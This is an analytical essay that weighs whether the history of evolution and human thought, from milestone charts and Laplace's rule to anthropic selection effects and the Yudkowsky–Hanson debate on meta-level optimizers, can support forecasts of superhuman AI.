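The longest list comes from futurists. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted milestones from the history of life and technology, with the age of each event on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. The gaps between events shrink so regularly that the points fall close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, and Kurzweil took this as evidence that change is accelerating toward a singularity. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), the physicist Theodore Modis complained that Kurzweil and his followers neglected precise definitions, careful data checks and estimates of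 uncertainty.

Modis knew the problem firsthand, because he had published a chart of the same kind in 2002. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he combined the choices of twelve respected sources with his own to produce 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the internet. He generally averaged the dates of events that clustered together, so many of the milestone dates don't correspond to a single event.

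The choice of milestones can make history appear to accelerate. Suppose a historian picks one event from about a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is then about a tenth of the one before, whatever the events were. People tend to choose this way because they know recent history in much more detail than ancient history. A scholar with the same habit in 1500 would have found the same pattern, with the gaps shrinking toward 1500.

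People who agree on the milestones can still disagree about the curve. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* revisits Modis's forecasts twenty years later. An exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His preferred S-shaped curve, on which change has already begun to slow, put the next milestone around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology. But someone else could easily count the deep learning breakthroughs of the 2010s as one of the missing milestones, and the disagreement can't be settled without a definition of a milestone.

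The table shows how many entries each list has and in how many of them one optimizer produces another. An entry is included in the second number only if the new thing itself searches for better designs or actions.

| List | Entries | Cases of one optimizer producing another |
|---|---|---|
| Liron | 2 before AI | 1 |
| Szathmary and Maynard Smith | 8 | 1 (human societies) |
| Szathmáry | 7 | 1 (societies with language) |
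| West and colleagues | 5 kinds | 0 |
| Dennett | 4 | 3 |
| Modis | 28 | 1, spread over several entries |

A longer list therefore doesn't provide more evidence for the argument. Modis's list has 28 entries, but most of them, such as the formation of the Milky Way or the first flowering plants, have nothing to do with new optimizers, and several cover the rise of humans. Hanson instead lists jumps in economic growth, including farming and industry, which changed what people did without replacing the human brain.

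### Jastrow's trend and Gould's reply

In *The Enchanted Loom* (1981), the astronomer Robert Jastrow based his version of the argument on a "seemingly inexorable trend toward greater intelligence in the higher animals" rather than on a list of optimizers. He concluded that, if the past is any guide, "mankind is destined to have a still more intelligent successor". He expected the successor to be made of silicon.

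The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1982 and objected mainly that life as a whole shows no such trend. Most multicellular animals are insects, which have done very well without becoming more intelligent. For five-sixths of life's history there were only bacteria and blue-green algae, which looked much the same at the end as at the beginning. Jastrow could only describe this period as "some three billion years of invisible progress". Gould argued that life is a bush with millions of branches, and that Jastrow had picked out the one that leads to us and called it a ladder.

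Even our own branch, in Gould's view, had long periods of stability and occasional unpredictable changes instead of steady progress. Many of those changes depended on luck. He asked whether horses would now be praising good legs as the universal measure of advance if the primates had died out with the dinosaurs. Any species that looks back along its ancestry will find a trend toward whatever it happens to be good at.

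Jastrow could answer that a forecast of a more intelligent successor only needs the most intelligent creature alive to become more intelligent over time, not every branch to improve, so bacteria are no evidence against it. This is a fair reply, but the record for intelligence could rise even if evolution didn't favor intelligence. Szathmáry describes the standard explanation for rising complexity as a random walk next to a wall. Life began about as simple as it could be, so lineages changing at random could become more complex but not much simpler, and the record for complexity rose. Gould cited a similar result for body size. With a fixed number of lineages, a record of this kind grows roughly with the square root of time, so it rises ever more slowly. Szathmáry treats the random walk only as a baseline, and it may well not explain the human brain. Still, a rising record is not enough to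 show that evolution favors intelligence, let alone that the rise will continue at the same pace.

Gould also argued that even a real trend produced by natural selection would not carry over to machines that people design and sell. "Computers do not breed", he wrote. This is a strong objection to Jastrow, who extended one curve through two unrelated processes. It is a weaker objection to the argument from past optimizers, which claims only that one optimizer can build another, but it still means that forecasters have to study how people build machines, not how quickly brains evolved.

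Gould's "bush" also allows some kinds of order. Godfrey-Smith points out that one ability may always have to evolve before another, even if different branches evolve them separately. In the survey he used, every animal group with trial-and-error learning also had the simpler ability to learn that one event predicts another, but not every group with the simpler ability had trial-and-error learning. If thinking and culture depend on earlier kinds of learning in the same way, there is a real sequence in the history of life. We could use it to work out what had to come before human thought, but it would not imply that anything has to follow.

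Despite all this, Gould found Jastrow's argument about computers "provocative and conceivably correct in outline". The argument rested mostly on miniaturization. A computer made of vacuum tubes would have to be several times larger than New York to match even an early hominid, but silicon chips were shrinking quickly. Gould suspected that insight and wit might need only a vast increase in the number of circuits and connections. He also noted that gradual changes can have sudden effects; water at 50 degrees, for example, is not half boiling. He preferred to call the move to machine intelligence "a true discontinuity in the earth's history". But predicting when water will boil requires knowing its boiling point, and nobody knew the equivalent for computers.

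### Wright's global brain

With recent progress in AI, people are again proposing trends like Jastrow's. In *The God Test*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) calls the arrival of AI a major threshold in the planet's history and thinks the story that began with the origin of life is approaching a climax. According to Bayesian Investor's review of the book, also titled *The God Test* (2026), Wright does not consider even the origin of language or the Cambrian explosion, the rapid spread of new animal forms over 500 million years ago, comparable to AI.

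Wright orders his sequence by level of organization, not by intelligence. In *The God We Deserve*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, he starts with strands of self-copying information, which built cells. Cells formed multicellular organisms, some of which formed societies. Human societies then began a second, cultural evolution and grew from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms and eventually to something close to a global community. In his sequence, the next step is a "global brain" in which people and AI systems would both serve as neurons, rather than a machine that outthinks us. Wright takes this idea from the priest and paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

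Wright's evidence that evolution has a direction is that multicellular life, eyes and wings each evolved several times independently. He does not think this requires any mysterious force. Repetition is better evidence than a single upward trend, because it suggests that these steps are fairly easy for selection to produce. But it supports only the steps that repeated. Language and human-style cumulative culture, which matter most for a forecast about AI, arose in only one surviving lineage. Finite Ape's *The God Test*, another review, denies that evolution has any overall direction, because selection favors simplicity when simplicity is an advantage. Cats' brains, for instance, shrank after domestication.

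A global brain would also have to become a new kind of individual, which by West and colleagues' definition happens only when conflict inside a group almost disappears. They think human societies have not completed this step. Wright more or less admits the difficulty when he argues that people will have to cooperate much better for the transition to go well. His list gives a direction, but whether the next step happens depends on politics.

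Wright also says that language models "take shape by a kind of natural selection" and that their training compresses long stretches of human evolution into months. If that is right, AI is closer to a very fast rerun of natural selection than to a third kind of optimizer. Finite Ape objects that ordinary training has no population of competing variants to select from. This is true of gradient descent, though training could still produce some of the same abilities as evolution in a different way.

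Some of the same events can also support a much less dramatic forecast. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, takes multicellular life as its main precedent. Trees and mammals needed ways for cells to stick together, communicate and control their genes, and these abilities evolved bit by bit. The article infers that AI will probably advance incrementally too, and that it will first merge with existing institutions, for example in companies with human owners and machine-run research. This may be a reasonable guess about how AI will spread, but it is little help in predicting how fast, because a process can pass through every intermediate step quickly.

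## How much so few past cases can prove

Natural selection began by chance and then produced human thought, so Liron's sequence contains only one case of an optimizer producing another. The forecast that human thought will in turn produce something much better is based on that one case.

### One success in one trial

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the rule of succession for estimating a chance from a short record. If something happened in s of n trials, the rule gives a chance of (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that it happens in the next trial. Suppose natural selection was one trial, which succeeded by producing a much better optimizer, and human thought is the next. The chance that human thought also succeeds is then (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 2/3.

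Most of this figure comes from Laplace's assumption, made before looking at any evidence, that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With that assumption, the rule gives 1/2 when there have been no trials, and including the whole history of life raises the result by 17 percentage points.

The assumption is hard to defend here. Many processes succeed only in rare cases, as *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out, so rates very close to zero deserve more weight than Laplace gave them. His rule would also have put the chance of nuclear war in 1950 at one in two, when a second country had only just acquired the atomic bomb. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives that example and recommends choosing a starting chance that fits the case, based on similar events or common sense. With that approach, one success raises a starting chance of one in ten to 2/11,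 or about 18 percent, and a starting chance of one in a hundred to about 2 percent.

The starting point can also be too low. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Laplace's Rule of Succession* argues that "always" and "never" are often more likely than any particular rate between them. If "always" and "never" each get a quarter of the probability and Laplace's even spread gets the other half, one success rules out "never" and raises the estimated chance of another success to 5/6. So after the same single case, a reasonable person could put that chance at 2 percent or 83 percent, depending on the starting point.

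It is also unclear what counts as a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists whose region has gone ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade, while the other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52 percent. The same problem arises with natural selection, which also produced animal brains and immune systems that never overtook it. If it made ten optimizers and only human thought overtook it, the rule gives the next optimizer a 2/12, or one in six, chance of overtaking its maker.

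None of these estimates includes a date. Sevilla and Erdil offer another formula for events in continuous time: if something has not happened in T years, the chance that it happens in the next t years is 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + t/T). If we start the clock 100,000 years ago, when people may already have had language, the chance of a much better optimizer in the next century is 0.1 percent. If we start it in 1956, when AI research became a field, the chance is 59 percent. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* recommends starting when the event first became much more likely, which favors 1956. But anyone who picks 1956 for that reason is basing the forecast on what they know about computers rather than on the sequence of past optimizers.

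### Only thinkers can look back

The one success may be even weaker evidence than it appears, because if natural selection had never produced thinkers on Earth, no one would be here to observe the failure.

Suppose a thousand planets have life, and natural selection produces thinkers on either 90 percent of them (the "easy" hypothesis) or 10 percent (the "hard" hypothesis). Both hypotheses seem equally likely at first. Someone who ignores the selection effect notes that Earth had a 0.9 chance of producing thinkers if "easy" is true and a 0.1 chance if "hard" is true. Earth did produce thinkers, so this person raises the probability of "easy" from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

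But thinkers live on 900 of the planets if the step is easy and on 100 if it is hard, and either way all of them find that their own planet produced thinkers. On this reasoning, the observation doesn't favor either hypothesis, and the probability of "easy" stays at 0.5.

Some philosophers would raise the probability that the step is easy back to 0.9, because they take your own existence as a reason to favor hypotheses with more observers. If the step is easy, there are nine times as many planets with thinkers, and so about nine times as many observers. They would therefore give "easy" nine times the weight of "hard".

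*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) traces the last two answers to rival principles. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist, which gives 0.5. The Self-Indication Assumption adds the extra weight for hypotheses with many observers, which gives 0.9.

They use a thought experiment to show how far the principles diverge. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Before you learn your room number, self-sampling makes heads and tails equally likely, while self-indication makes tails a hundred times likelier. You then learn you are in one of the first ten rooms. Self-sampling now gives heads a probability of 100/101, while self-indication makes heads and tails equally likely.

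Philosophers have not settled which principle is right. Self-indication awkwardly implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like them must become certain of it. Cautious forecasters will probably prefer 0.5.

Laplace's rule runs into the same difficulty. Sevilla and Erdil advise forecasters to leave out any success that their way of collecting data made certain. A forecaster whose record of pandemics starts with the earliest known one, for example, should not count that pandemic. If we leave out the arrival of thinkers for the same reason, the record of successions has no usable trials left, and the rule goes back to its starting probability of 1/2.

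Even the more generous estimate of 0.9 covers only how often natural selection produces thinkers. We have no completed case to show whether thinkers go on to build something better than themselves.

### Blind evolution and deliberate engineers

Shulman and Bostrom mainly discuss a related argument that does not depend on counting successions. It holds that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who can aim for that result, should achieve it before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to aviation, since birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers has made a similar argument.

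In one version, engineers would rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power this would take. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (around 100,000), insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Adding other animals brings the total to perhaps 10²⁵. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶. At the rate hardware was improving, computers would barely have reached the bottom of the range after another century. The full year's run would take between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, a range that includes Cotra's later estimate of 10⁴¹.

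Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. A lot of natural selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether removing such waste would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubted that this version of the argument would succeed.

In the other version, evolution's success is a sign that intelligence is not an especially hard problem, whatever method engineers use. It also depends on the premise that engineers can solve problems that were manageable for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for this premise has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Someone confident enough in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

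Both versions assume that intelligence was reasonably easy to evolve, so the selection effect applies again. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence, but anyone on one of those rare planets would still find that evolution had produced them. People who accept the self-indication assumption can dismiss this possibility almost completely. Even if other evidence favored it by a trillion trillion to one, they should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. Everyone else needs evidence that the selection effect does not distort.

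### Octopuses, crows and locks

Abilities that evolved more than once provide some of that evidence. Every step on the way to human intelligence must have happened at least once among our ancestors, or we would not be here. But the selection effect does not require any of those steps to have happened twice, or in animals outside our line.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. This suggests that complex learning and tool use probably did not require extraordinary luck once animals had nervous systems.

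Shulman and Bostrom draw only cautious conclusions from this because, by their account, nervous systems evolved only once. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, developed in many separate lineages, but all of them use opsins, proteins the common ancestor already had. A crow's mind might also be a dead end, like a chess program that beats every human but cannot be adapted to anything else.

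No other surviving species has reached the human level. That is weak evidence that the last stretch was hard, since the first species to get there may occupy the niche and keep others out, and humans have driven many species extinct.

The timing of evolution is a second source of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that humans evolved surprisingly late in the period when Earth can support life. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have only another billion years before the sun makes it uninhabitable. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should probably find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that Earth is a rare exception.

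Shulman and Bostrom quote Hanson's illustration of this kind of luck, in which someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The hardest lock takes 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the people who succeed. For those people, the hard locks all took roughly equal times, whether they usually take one hour or a hundred, and about as much time was left over at the end. The time Earth will remain habitable is therefore evidence of how many improbable steps led to intelligence, but not of how improbable each one was. With seven such steps, only 21 percent of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one of these steps occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

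This reasoning assumes that Earth was suitable for complex life long before it evolved. Mills, Macalady and colleagues suggest in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) that there may have been no improbable steps. Complex cells and animals could not live on the early Earth, and its surface environment took billions of years to change. Humans would then have evolved late because the conditions they needed developed late. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

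Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the improbable steps but adds long delays while each one transformed the planet, which reduces the number of steps to two or three. His candidates include oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells. If those were the improbable steps, they hardly matter for AI, because engineers do not have to reinvent either. An improbable step at the end would matter much more, and all eight of the earlier lists that Mills and colleagues compare include the rise of *Homo sapiens* as an improbable step.

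Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument, but not severely. That seems fair, but their conclusion is only about whether engineers can build human-level AI. They were writing in 2012, and what AI systems can do now is much more direct evidence on that question than the nervous system of an octopus. Knowing whether intelligence evolved through luck, early or late, wouldn't help a forecaster estimate how much better than people a machine would be or how abruptly it would appear.

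### The first replicator

Yudkowsky used the history of life to show that past trends can fail to predict the most important events. In his essay *The First World Takeover* (2008), he imagines an observer who has watched the universe from the Big Bang until just before life began. For those nine billion years, nothing had searched for better designs and built on what it found.

Suppose a replicator then formed by an accident with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and made ten billion copies of itself. Its pattern would still be extremely rare, and any mountain on the early Earth would outweigh all the copies. An observer who measured importance by quantity would have ignored it. But some copies contained errors, and a few of these altered copies replicated better. Yudkowsky wrote that "no extrapolation of previous trends could have spotted it". A description of a squirrel would have sounded insane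 to the observer. He admitted that he might not have done any better, and might have expected the replicator to fill its tide pool and stop.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a powerful new optimizer just because nothing like it has happened before, but it is much weaker support for a forecast. The same story could be used to defend a prediction of any unprecedented event, including those that never happen, and Yudkowsky chose the replicator because we already know that it mattered. The story also doesn't add a second succession to the record. The selection effect applies here too, because every observer we know of descends from a replicator.

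A reader named Tyrrell noticed another problem. The essay's lesson is that a great break comes from somewhere existing models do not cover. But Hanson's models already included a great break, which he expected to come from emulations of human brains. If people can see a change coming, they differ in the most important way from Yudkowsky's observer, who could not foresee it.

### Believer and Skeptic

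A few days later Yudkowsky applied the same idea to the arrival of humans. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two characters who have never seen an intelligence argue about what hominids with language might do. Believer thinks that brains could design complex machinery about a thousand times faster than evolution. Skeptic objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that a hand axe is nothing compared with a dividing cell. Skeptic also asks how brains could make anything without ribosomes, the structures that build proteins inside cells, and Believer can only answer that brains will think of a way.

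The joke is that Believer is far too timid. Believer's boldest prediction is that in a billion years, more highly evolved brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years.

When a reader asked how the dialogue was not a surface analogy, Yudkowsky replied, "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." Another reader called it a brilliant parable on behalf of possibility but said it had no bearing on probability. Yudkowsky said his main aim was to counter absurdity bias, the habit of rejecting an idea because it sounds strange. He also said he picked his analogies using knowledge that the analogies do not contain.

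The second reader's verdict seems right. Skeptic loses only because we know what happened later. If the characters had been discussing crows or octopuses, Skeptic could have used nearly all the same arguments and would have been right for hundreds of millions of years. Someone who hears that AI will soon outdo human thought is like a person hearing one of these conversations without knowing which animal it is about.

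Commenting on the dialogue, Hanson raised the more useful question of what would stop an AI's discoveries from spreading to its rivals. Species cannot normally exchange genes, so improvements in early human brains could not spread to other apes. Within human societies, though, people copy one another's inventions, which limits how far the first inventor gets ahead. Yudkowsky answered that an AI's discoveries would mostly be improvements to its own mind, and that a person cannot install a better algorithm in their cortex. This answer applies better to human rivals than to other AIs. Still, Hanson and Yudkowsky were now arguing about a mechanism, and the parable alone could not have settled that argument.

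### Causes and categories

Laplace calculated from 5,000 years of sunrises alone that the odds of the sun rising the next day were about 1.8 million to one. He added that the odds were far higher for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether anyone understands optimizers in that way.

Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems into three kinds. When every part behaves predictably, as with the first moon rocket, a strong inside view, meaning a detailed model of the causes, can predict something that has never happened. When a problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic, as with the schedule for a construction project, it is better to take the outside view and assume that things will go as they usually do. For something really new, he thought that both methods fail and that one can only take a weak inside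 view, which means picturing the causes and drawing loose conclusions where the evidence is heavily one-sided.

His example was Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, had sustained the trend for decades. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, he would expect progress to speed up, whatever the historical graph looked like. He would not predict by how much, or even that progress would stay exponential. This is persuasive, though bottlenecks such as building factories could absorb much of the gain. He also tried to think of a past case where the causes of a trend had changed and this kind of reasoning had been tested against simple extrapolation. He could not find one, so the weak inside view had no track record.

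Hanson extrapolated from a series of past jumps in growth, but he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. He nonetheless denied that a new kind of event makes the record useless. He argued that abstractions exist so that people can learn about one thing from a different thing, and he still thought the abstractions of growth economics suited the creation of machine minds.

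Yudkowsky used Hanson's example of the hammer to show that choosing an abstraction takes some idea of the causes. Volume and mass don't fully determine how hard a tool is to carry. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either, but picturing how to fit it into a tool kit makes it clear that shape matters too. Yudkowsky also described two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. The first is to note that he is human and that hemlock has killed other humans. The second is to use biochemistry to work out what the poison will do to his nerves and muscles, which is possible even if nobody has ever drunk it. Only the second would work for a creature unlike any that had drunk hemlock before, and Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI was that kind of case.

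Yudkowsky is right on the narrow point that a category is useful for prediction only if its members share the causes that matter, but this applies equally to his own comparisons. The dawn of life was the only past event he would compare to self-improving AI, and he chose it because his theory holds that changes in the structure of a search matter most. That theory had faced hardly any tests, while Hanson's theories had faced many, although every economy in those tests depended on human minds.

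Yudkowsky's theory was hard to test against history. Hanson tried to derive predictions from it about when growth should have sped up, and Yudkowsky objected that growth is a poor measure of how well a process searches. For example, a new type of wolf that used 10 percent more energy and hunted 20 percent better could replace the old type while the total number of wolves fell, because each wolf would need more food. The objection is sound, but a theory that cannot use the record of growth needs other evidence, and until Yudkowsky produced some, Hanson had good reason to keep his own theories.

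## Whether past optimizers were limited by parts they could not change

Yudkowsky theorizes that earlier optimizers were slow because they could rarely improve themselves. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* he distinguishes the object level, which is what an optimizer produces, from the meta level, which is the optimizer's own structure. For natural selection, the object level includes dinosaurs, butterflies and cats, while the meta level is the cycle in which organisms mutate, reproduce and live or die. The object level has become far more complicated than the meta level, since a biologist can explain the cycle in an afternoon but nobody fully understands the organisms it produces.

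### Protected levels

Natural selection constantly changes genes, but those changes very rarely affect how selection works. A mutation that sharpens a cat's claws doesn't change how the next useful mutation arises and spreads. Yudkowsky calls the cycle of selection a protected level, a part that does the optimizing but isn't changed by what it produces. In human thought, the protected level is the brain. People have accumulated much science and technology, but they still think with the same cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers. Whoever discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, could not rewire their own brain to follow it.

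Every optimizer depends on something it cannot change, even if that is only the laws of physics. In the theory, a fixed part matters only if it does the searching. An AI that could redesign all of its own software would still depend on physics, but it could change every part of its search. Yudkowsky thought this would make it different from every optimizer since the first replicator.

Progress can speed up even while the protected level stays the same, because one adaptation or discovery often makes others possible. Yudkowsky compares this to someone jumping between islands, where good islands tend to lie near better ones but the jumper's legs never get stronger. Occasionally a change does improve the protected level. His examples are cells, DNA and sex for natural selection, and writing and science for human thought. After such a change, he wrote, history "enters a new epoch and everything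 proceeds faster from there".

He did not think these changes were especially clever. He thought any smart programmer considering the problem would take no more than ten minutes to think of bundling genes together, storing information separately from working parts, and shuffling groups of genes. The changes had large effects because natural selection began by accident and was very inefficient.

Yudkowsky developed the theory further in *Life's Story Continues* (2008), where readers suggested that the meta level is less protected than he thought. One mentioned cone snails, whose venom genes mutate unusually fast. If the snails' own genes control that rate, they have changed how selection works on the venom, and nobody knows how many other species do something similar. Another reader noted that animals use their brains to choose mates, so brains influence which genes for brains get passed on.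 These are reasonable objections to the claim that such changes are rare. But faster mutation in cone snail venom genes affects much less of life than sex does, so the weaker claim that broad changes are rare could still be true.

### Slope, resources and efficiency

*Life's Story Continues* breaks down the speed of an optimizer into three quantities:

- *Slope* is how many better designs lie close to the current one, and how much better they are.
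- *Resources* are what the search has to work with, such as the number of individuals in a population or the amount of computing power.
- *Efficiency* is how much searching the optimizer gets out of those resources, which depends on its structure.

A change to the meta level mainly changes efficiency. Yudkowsky guessed how resources would matter in a simple case, though he gave no formula for combining the three. A larger population produces more mutations, so the best one is likely to be better. He expected the speed of evolution to rise with the logarithm of the population if the benefits of useful mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which large benefits are much rarer than small ones. The speed would stop rising once the population was large enough to try every nearby mutation.

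A logarithm grows slowly. Under this assumption, the best of 1,000 useful mutations is on average about 7.5 times as good as a typical one, and the best of 100,000 is about 12 times as good, so having a hundred times as many mutations makes the best one only about 60 percent better. Yudkowsky said he was "just sort of eyeballing" and that biologists could test the idea in a laboratory.

Sex is his clearest example of a change in efficiency. If two useful mutations arise in different members of an asexual population, their carriers' descendants compete, and one mutation usually drives out the other. The lost mutation then has to arise again in the winning line. With sex, one descendant can inherit both, so selection finds good combinations sooner, even though the population is no larger and the available mutations are no better. MacKay makes the same claim mathematically in his model of sexual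 and asexual genomes.

Farming is harder to classify. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky published with their debate, Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming when considering major innovations. In his account, learning that seeds grow into plants was an object-level discovery with no direct effect on how people think. It eventually allowed a hundred times as many people to live in some areas, which increased the resources for human thought, although poor nutrition may have made each person think slightly worse. Later, tax collectors took farmers' surpluses, which supported governments, cities and specialists, and people in the cities invented writing.

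Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people would accumulate a hundred times as much knowledge, especially before writing and telephones. He thought specialists mattered more, because someone who spends a lifetime on one subject will probably get further than a hundred farmers who think about it now and then. On this account, farming increased resources first and efficiency only later, through specialization and writing.

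The three quantities are useful for describing what an innovation did, but they don't always show whether it reached the meta level. A cell's membrane keeps the products of its chemistry inside, so genes that make something useful get the benefit. Yudkowsky counted that mostly as an increase in slope and said that whether it was also a meta-level change was "a matter of taste". DNA also opened up many new designs and let organisms copy information more accurately, and he joked that his abstractions were already breaking down. This is a serious problem for testing the theory, since the result depends on which innovations count as meta-level changes.

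### Hanson's test

Hanson (2008), in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, read Yudkowsky's theory as ranking innovations by how much they should accelerate growth in capability, which he measured by population and the use of resources. The arrival of a new dominant optimizer should matter most, followed by changes to the meta level of an existing one. Object-level innovations that lead to others should matter least. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had given no theoretical argument for this ranking, but he tried to test it against history.

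| Size of acceleration | Where the ranking predicts it | What Hanson found |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | Natural selection and human culture | None of the five main fossil events; humans, farming and industry brought accelerations of similar size |
| Smaller, in biology | Cells and sex | Perhaps two of the five fossil events |
| Smaller, in human history | Writing and science | Accelerations with farming and industry, but probably not caused by writing or scientific thinking |
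| Smallest | Object-level innovations | The other fossil events, and probably farming |

The five fossil events were the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, filament-forming bacteria 3.5 billion years ago, single-celled eukaryotes (cells with nuclei) 1.8 billion years ago, sexual eukaryotes 1.1 billion years ago and animals 0.6 billion years ago. Hanson acknowledged that the fossil record is poor and concluded only that it doesn't strongly support the ranking.

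The fossil list could hardly have supported the top of the ranking, because natural selection presumably began before there were cells, among molecules that left no fossils, and the list ends hundreds of millions of years before humans. Hanson wrote that the arrival of human culture "isn't remotely as noticeable" as the five events. A reader objected that no earlier rocks contain pottery, and that many of North America's large animals disappeared around the time people arrived. The reader had a point, because a geologist in the far future would find human culture very noticeable.

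Human history is more of a problem for Yudkowsky. If the ranking is right, the arrival of humans should have accelerated growth much more than farming or industry did, but Hanson estimated that the three jumps were similar in size. He also doubted the causes the theory seemed to require. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little to help farming. He thought it more likely that people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. The dates support him more strongly than he suggested, since farming began more than ten thousand years ago and the earliest known writing, from Mesopotamia, is only a little over five thousand years old.

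As for industry, Hanson argued that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being particularly useful. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which became possible only once the economy was large and dense enough.

Yudkowsky agreed that farming came before writing. In his later account, settled farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. Hanson replied that writing was part of the change but unlikely to be the main cause of faster growth, and that specialization was a more promising candidate, though "still hard to see". They largely agreed on the order of events, which doesn't fit the ranking very well because an object-level change came first and eventually produced a meta-level one.

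### How old is sex?

The date for sex is the weakest on Hanson's list, and he put a question mark beside it. Paleontologists see early signs of sexual reproduction in a fossil red alga, now dated to about 1.05 billion years ago, but sex is probably older. Biologists think recombination, the shuffling of genes during sexual reproduction, goes back to the common ancestor of all living eukaryotes (The Tree of Sex consortium, 2025). Sex and the eukaryotic cell may therefore have arisen close together rather than 700 million years apart.

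That would be awkward for both men. Hanson would have four events instead of five, and perhaps two of those would fit the theory. Yudkowsky had dismissed the arrival of single-celled eukaryotes with "Meh, so what", but it may have coincided with his best example of a meta-level change. A reader gave another reason to take eukaryotes seriously. Their mitochondria, which supply energy, may have let them support much larger genomes. That would have sped up evolution and widened the range of designs it could reach.

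The revised date also makes any acceleration harder to see, since at least 400 million years passed between the first sexual eukaryotes and the first animals. Sex may have been necessary for animals to evolve, but not sufficient. If complex life appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable, as Mills and colleagues propose, that would also explain the delay.

The start of the list is uncertain too. Scientists still dispute the chemical traces of life from 3.8 billion years ago, and the oldest widely accepted fossils are about 3.5 billion years old. No one could distinguish the first cells from the first filaments using those fossils alone. With so few events and such uncertain dates, we can't learn much from the fossil record about how strongly meta-level changes affect the pace of evolution.

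### Measuring the search itself

In *Observing Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky first replied that growth is a poor measure of how well a process searches, the objection he illustrated with the wolves. Similarly, a better weapon is a successful invention, but it may reduce the population. He also recalled hearing that either Warren Buffett or Charles Munger dreaded technical improvements in some industries, because competition forces every company to buy the new machines and then pass the savings on to customers. The companies' profits alone would not show the improvement.

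For natural selection, Yudkowsky preferred to measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He expected sex to shorten that time and to raise the amount of complexity a species could maintain, but both effects are hard to see in fossils. He quoted George Williams's example of the liver fluke, a supposedly simple parasite that takes on several different bodies as it passes through a snail, onto a blade of grass and into a sheep, which makes it hard to say whether it is less advanced than a frog. Yudkowsky also did not know whether sex should lead to more species or fewer, since it speeds up adaptation but also keeps a population together by mixing its genes.

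This reply can be tested. At least in fast-breeding species, biologists can measure the speed of search directly by comparing how quickly sexual and asexual populations adapt.

*Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations* (Gray and Goddard, 2012) compared normal baker's yeast with a strain that could not shuffle its genes. Gray and Goddard created this strain by deleting two genes, and it still formed spores when starved. Both strains went through the same routine of growth and starvation for about 300 generations, with 11 rounds of sex for the strain that could have it. Some populations lived in comfortable conditions and others in hot, salty ones. Gray and Goddard measured fitness by making the evolved yeast compete with its ancestor.

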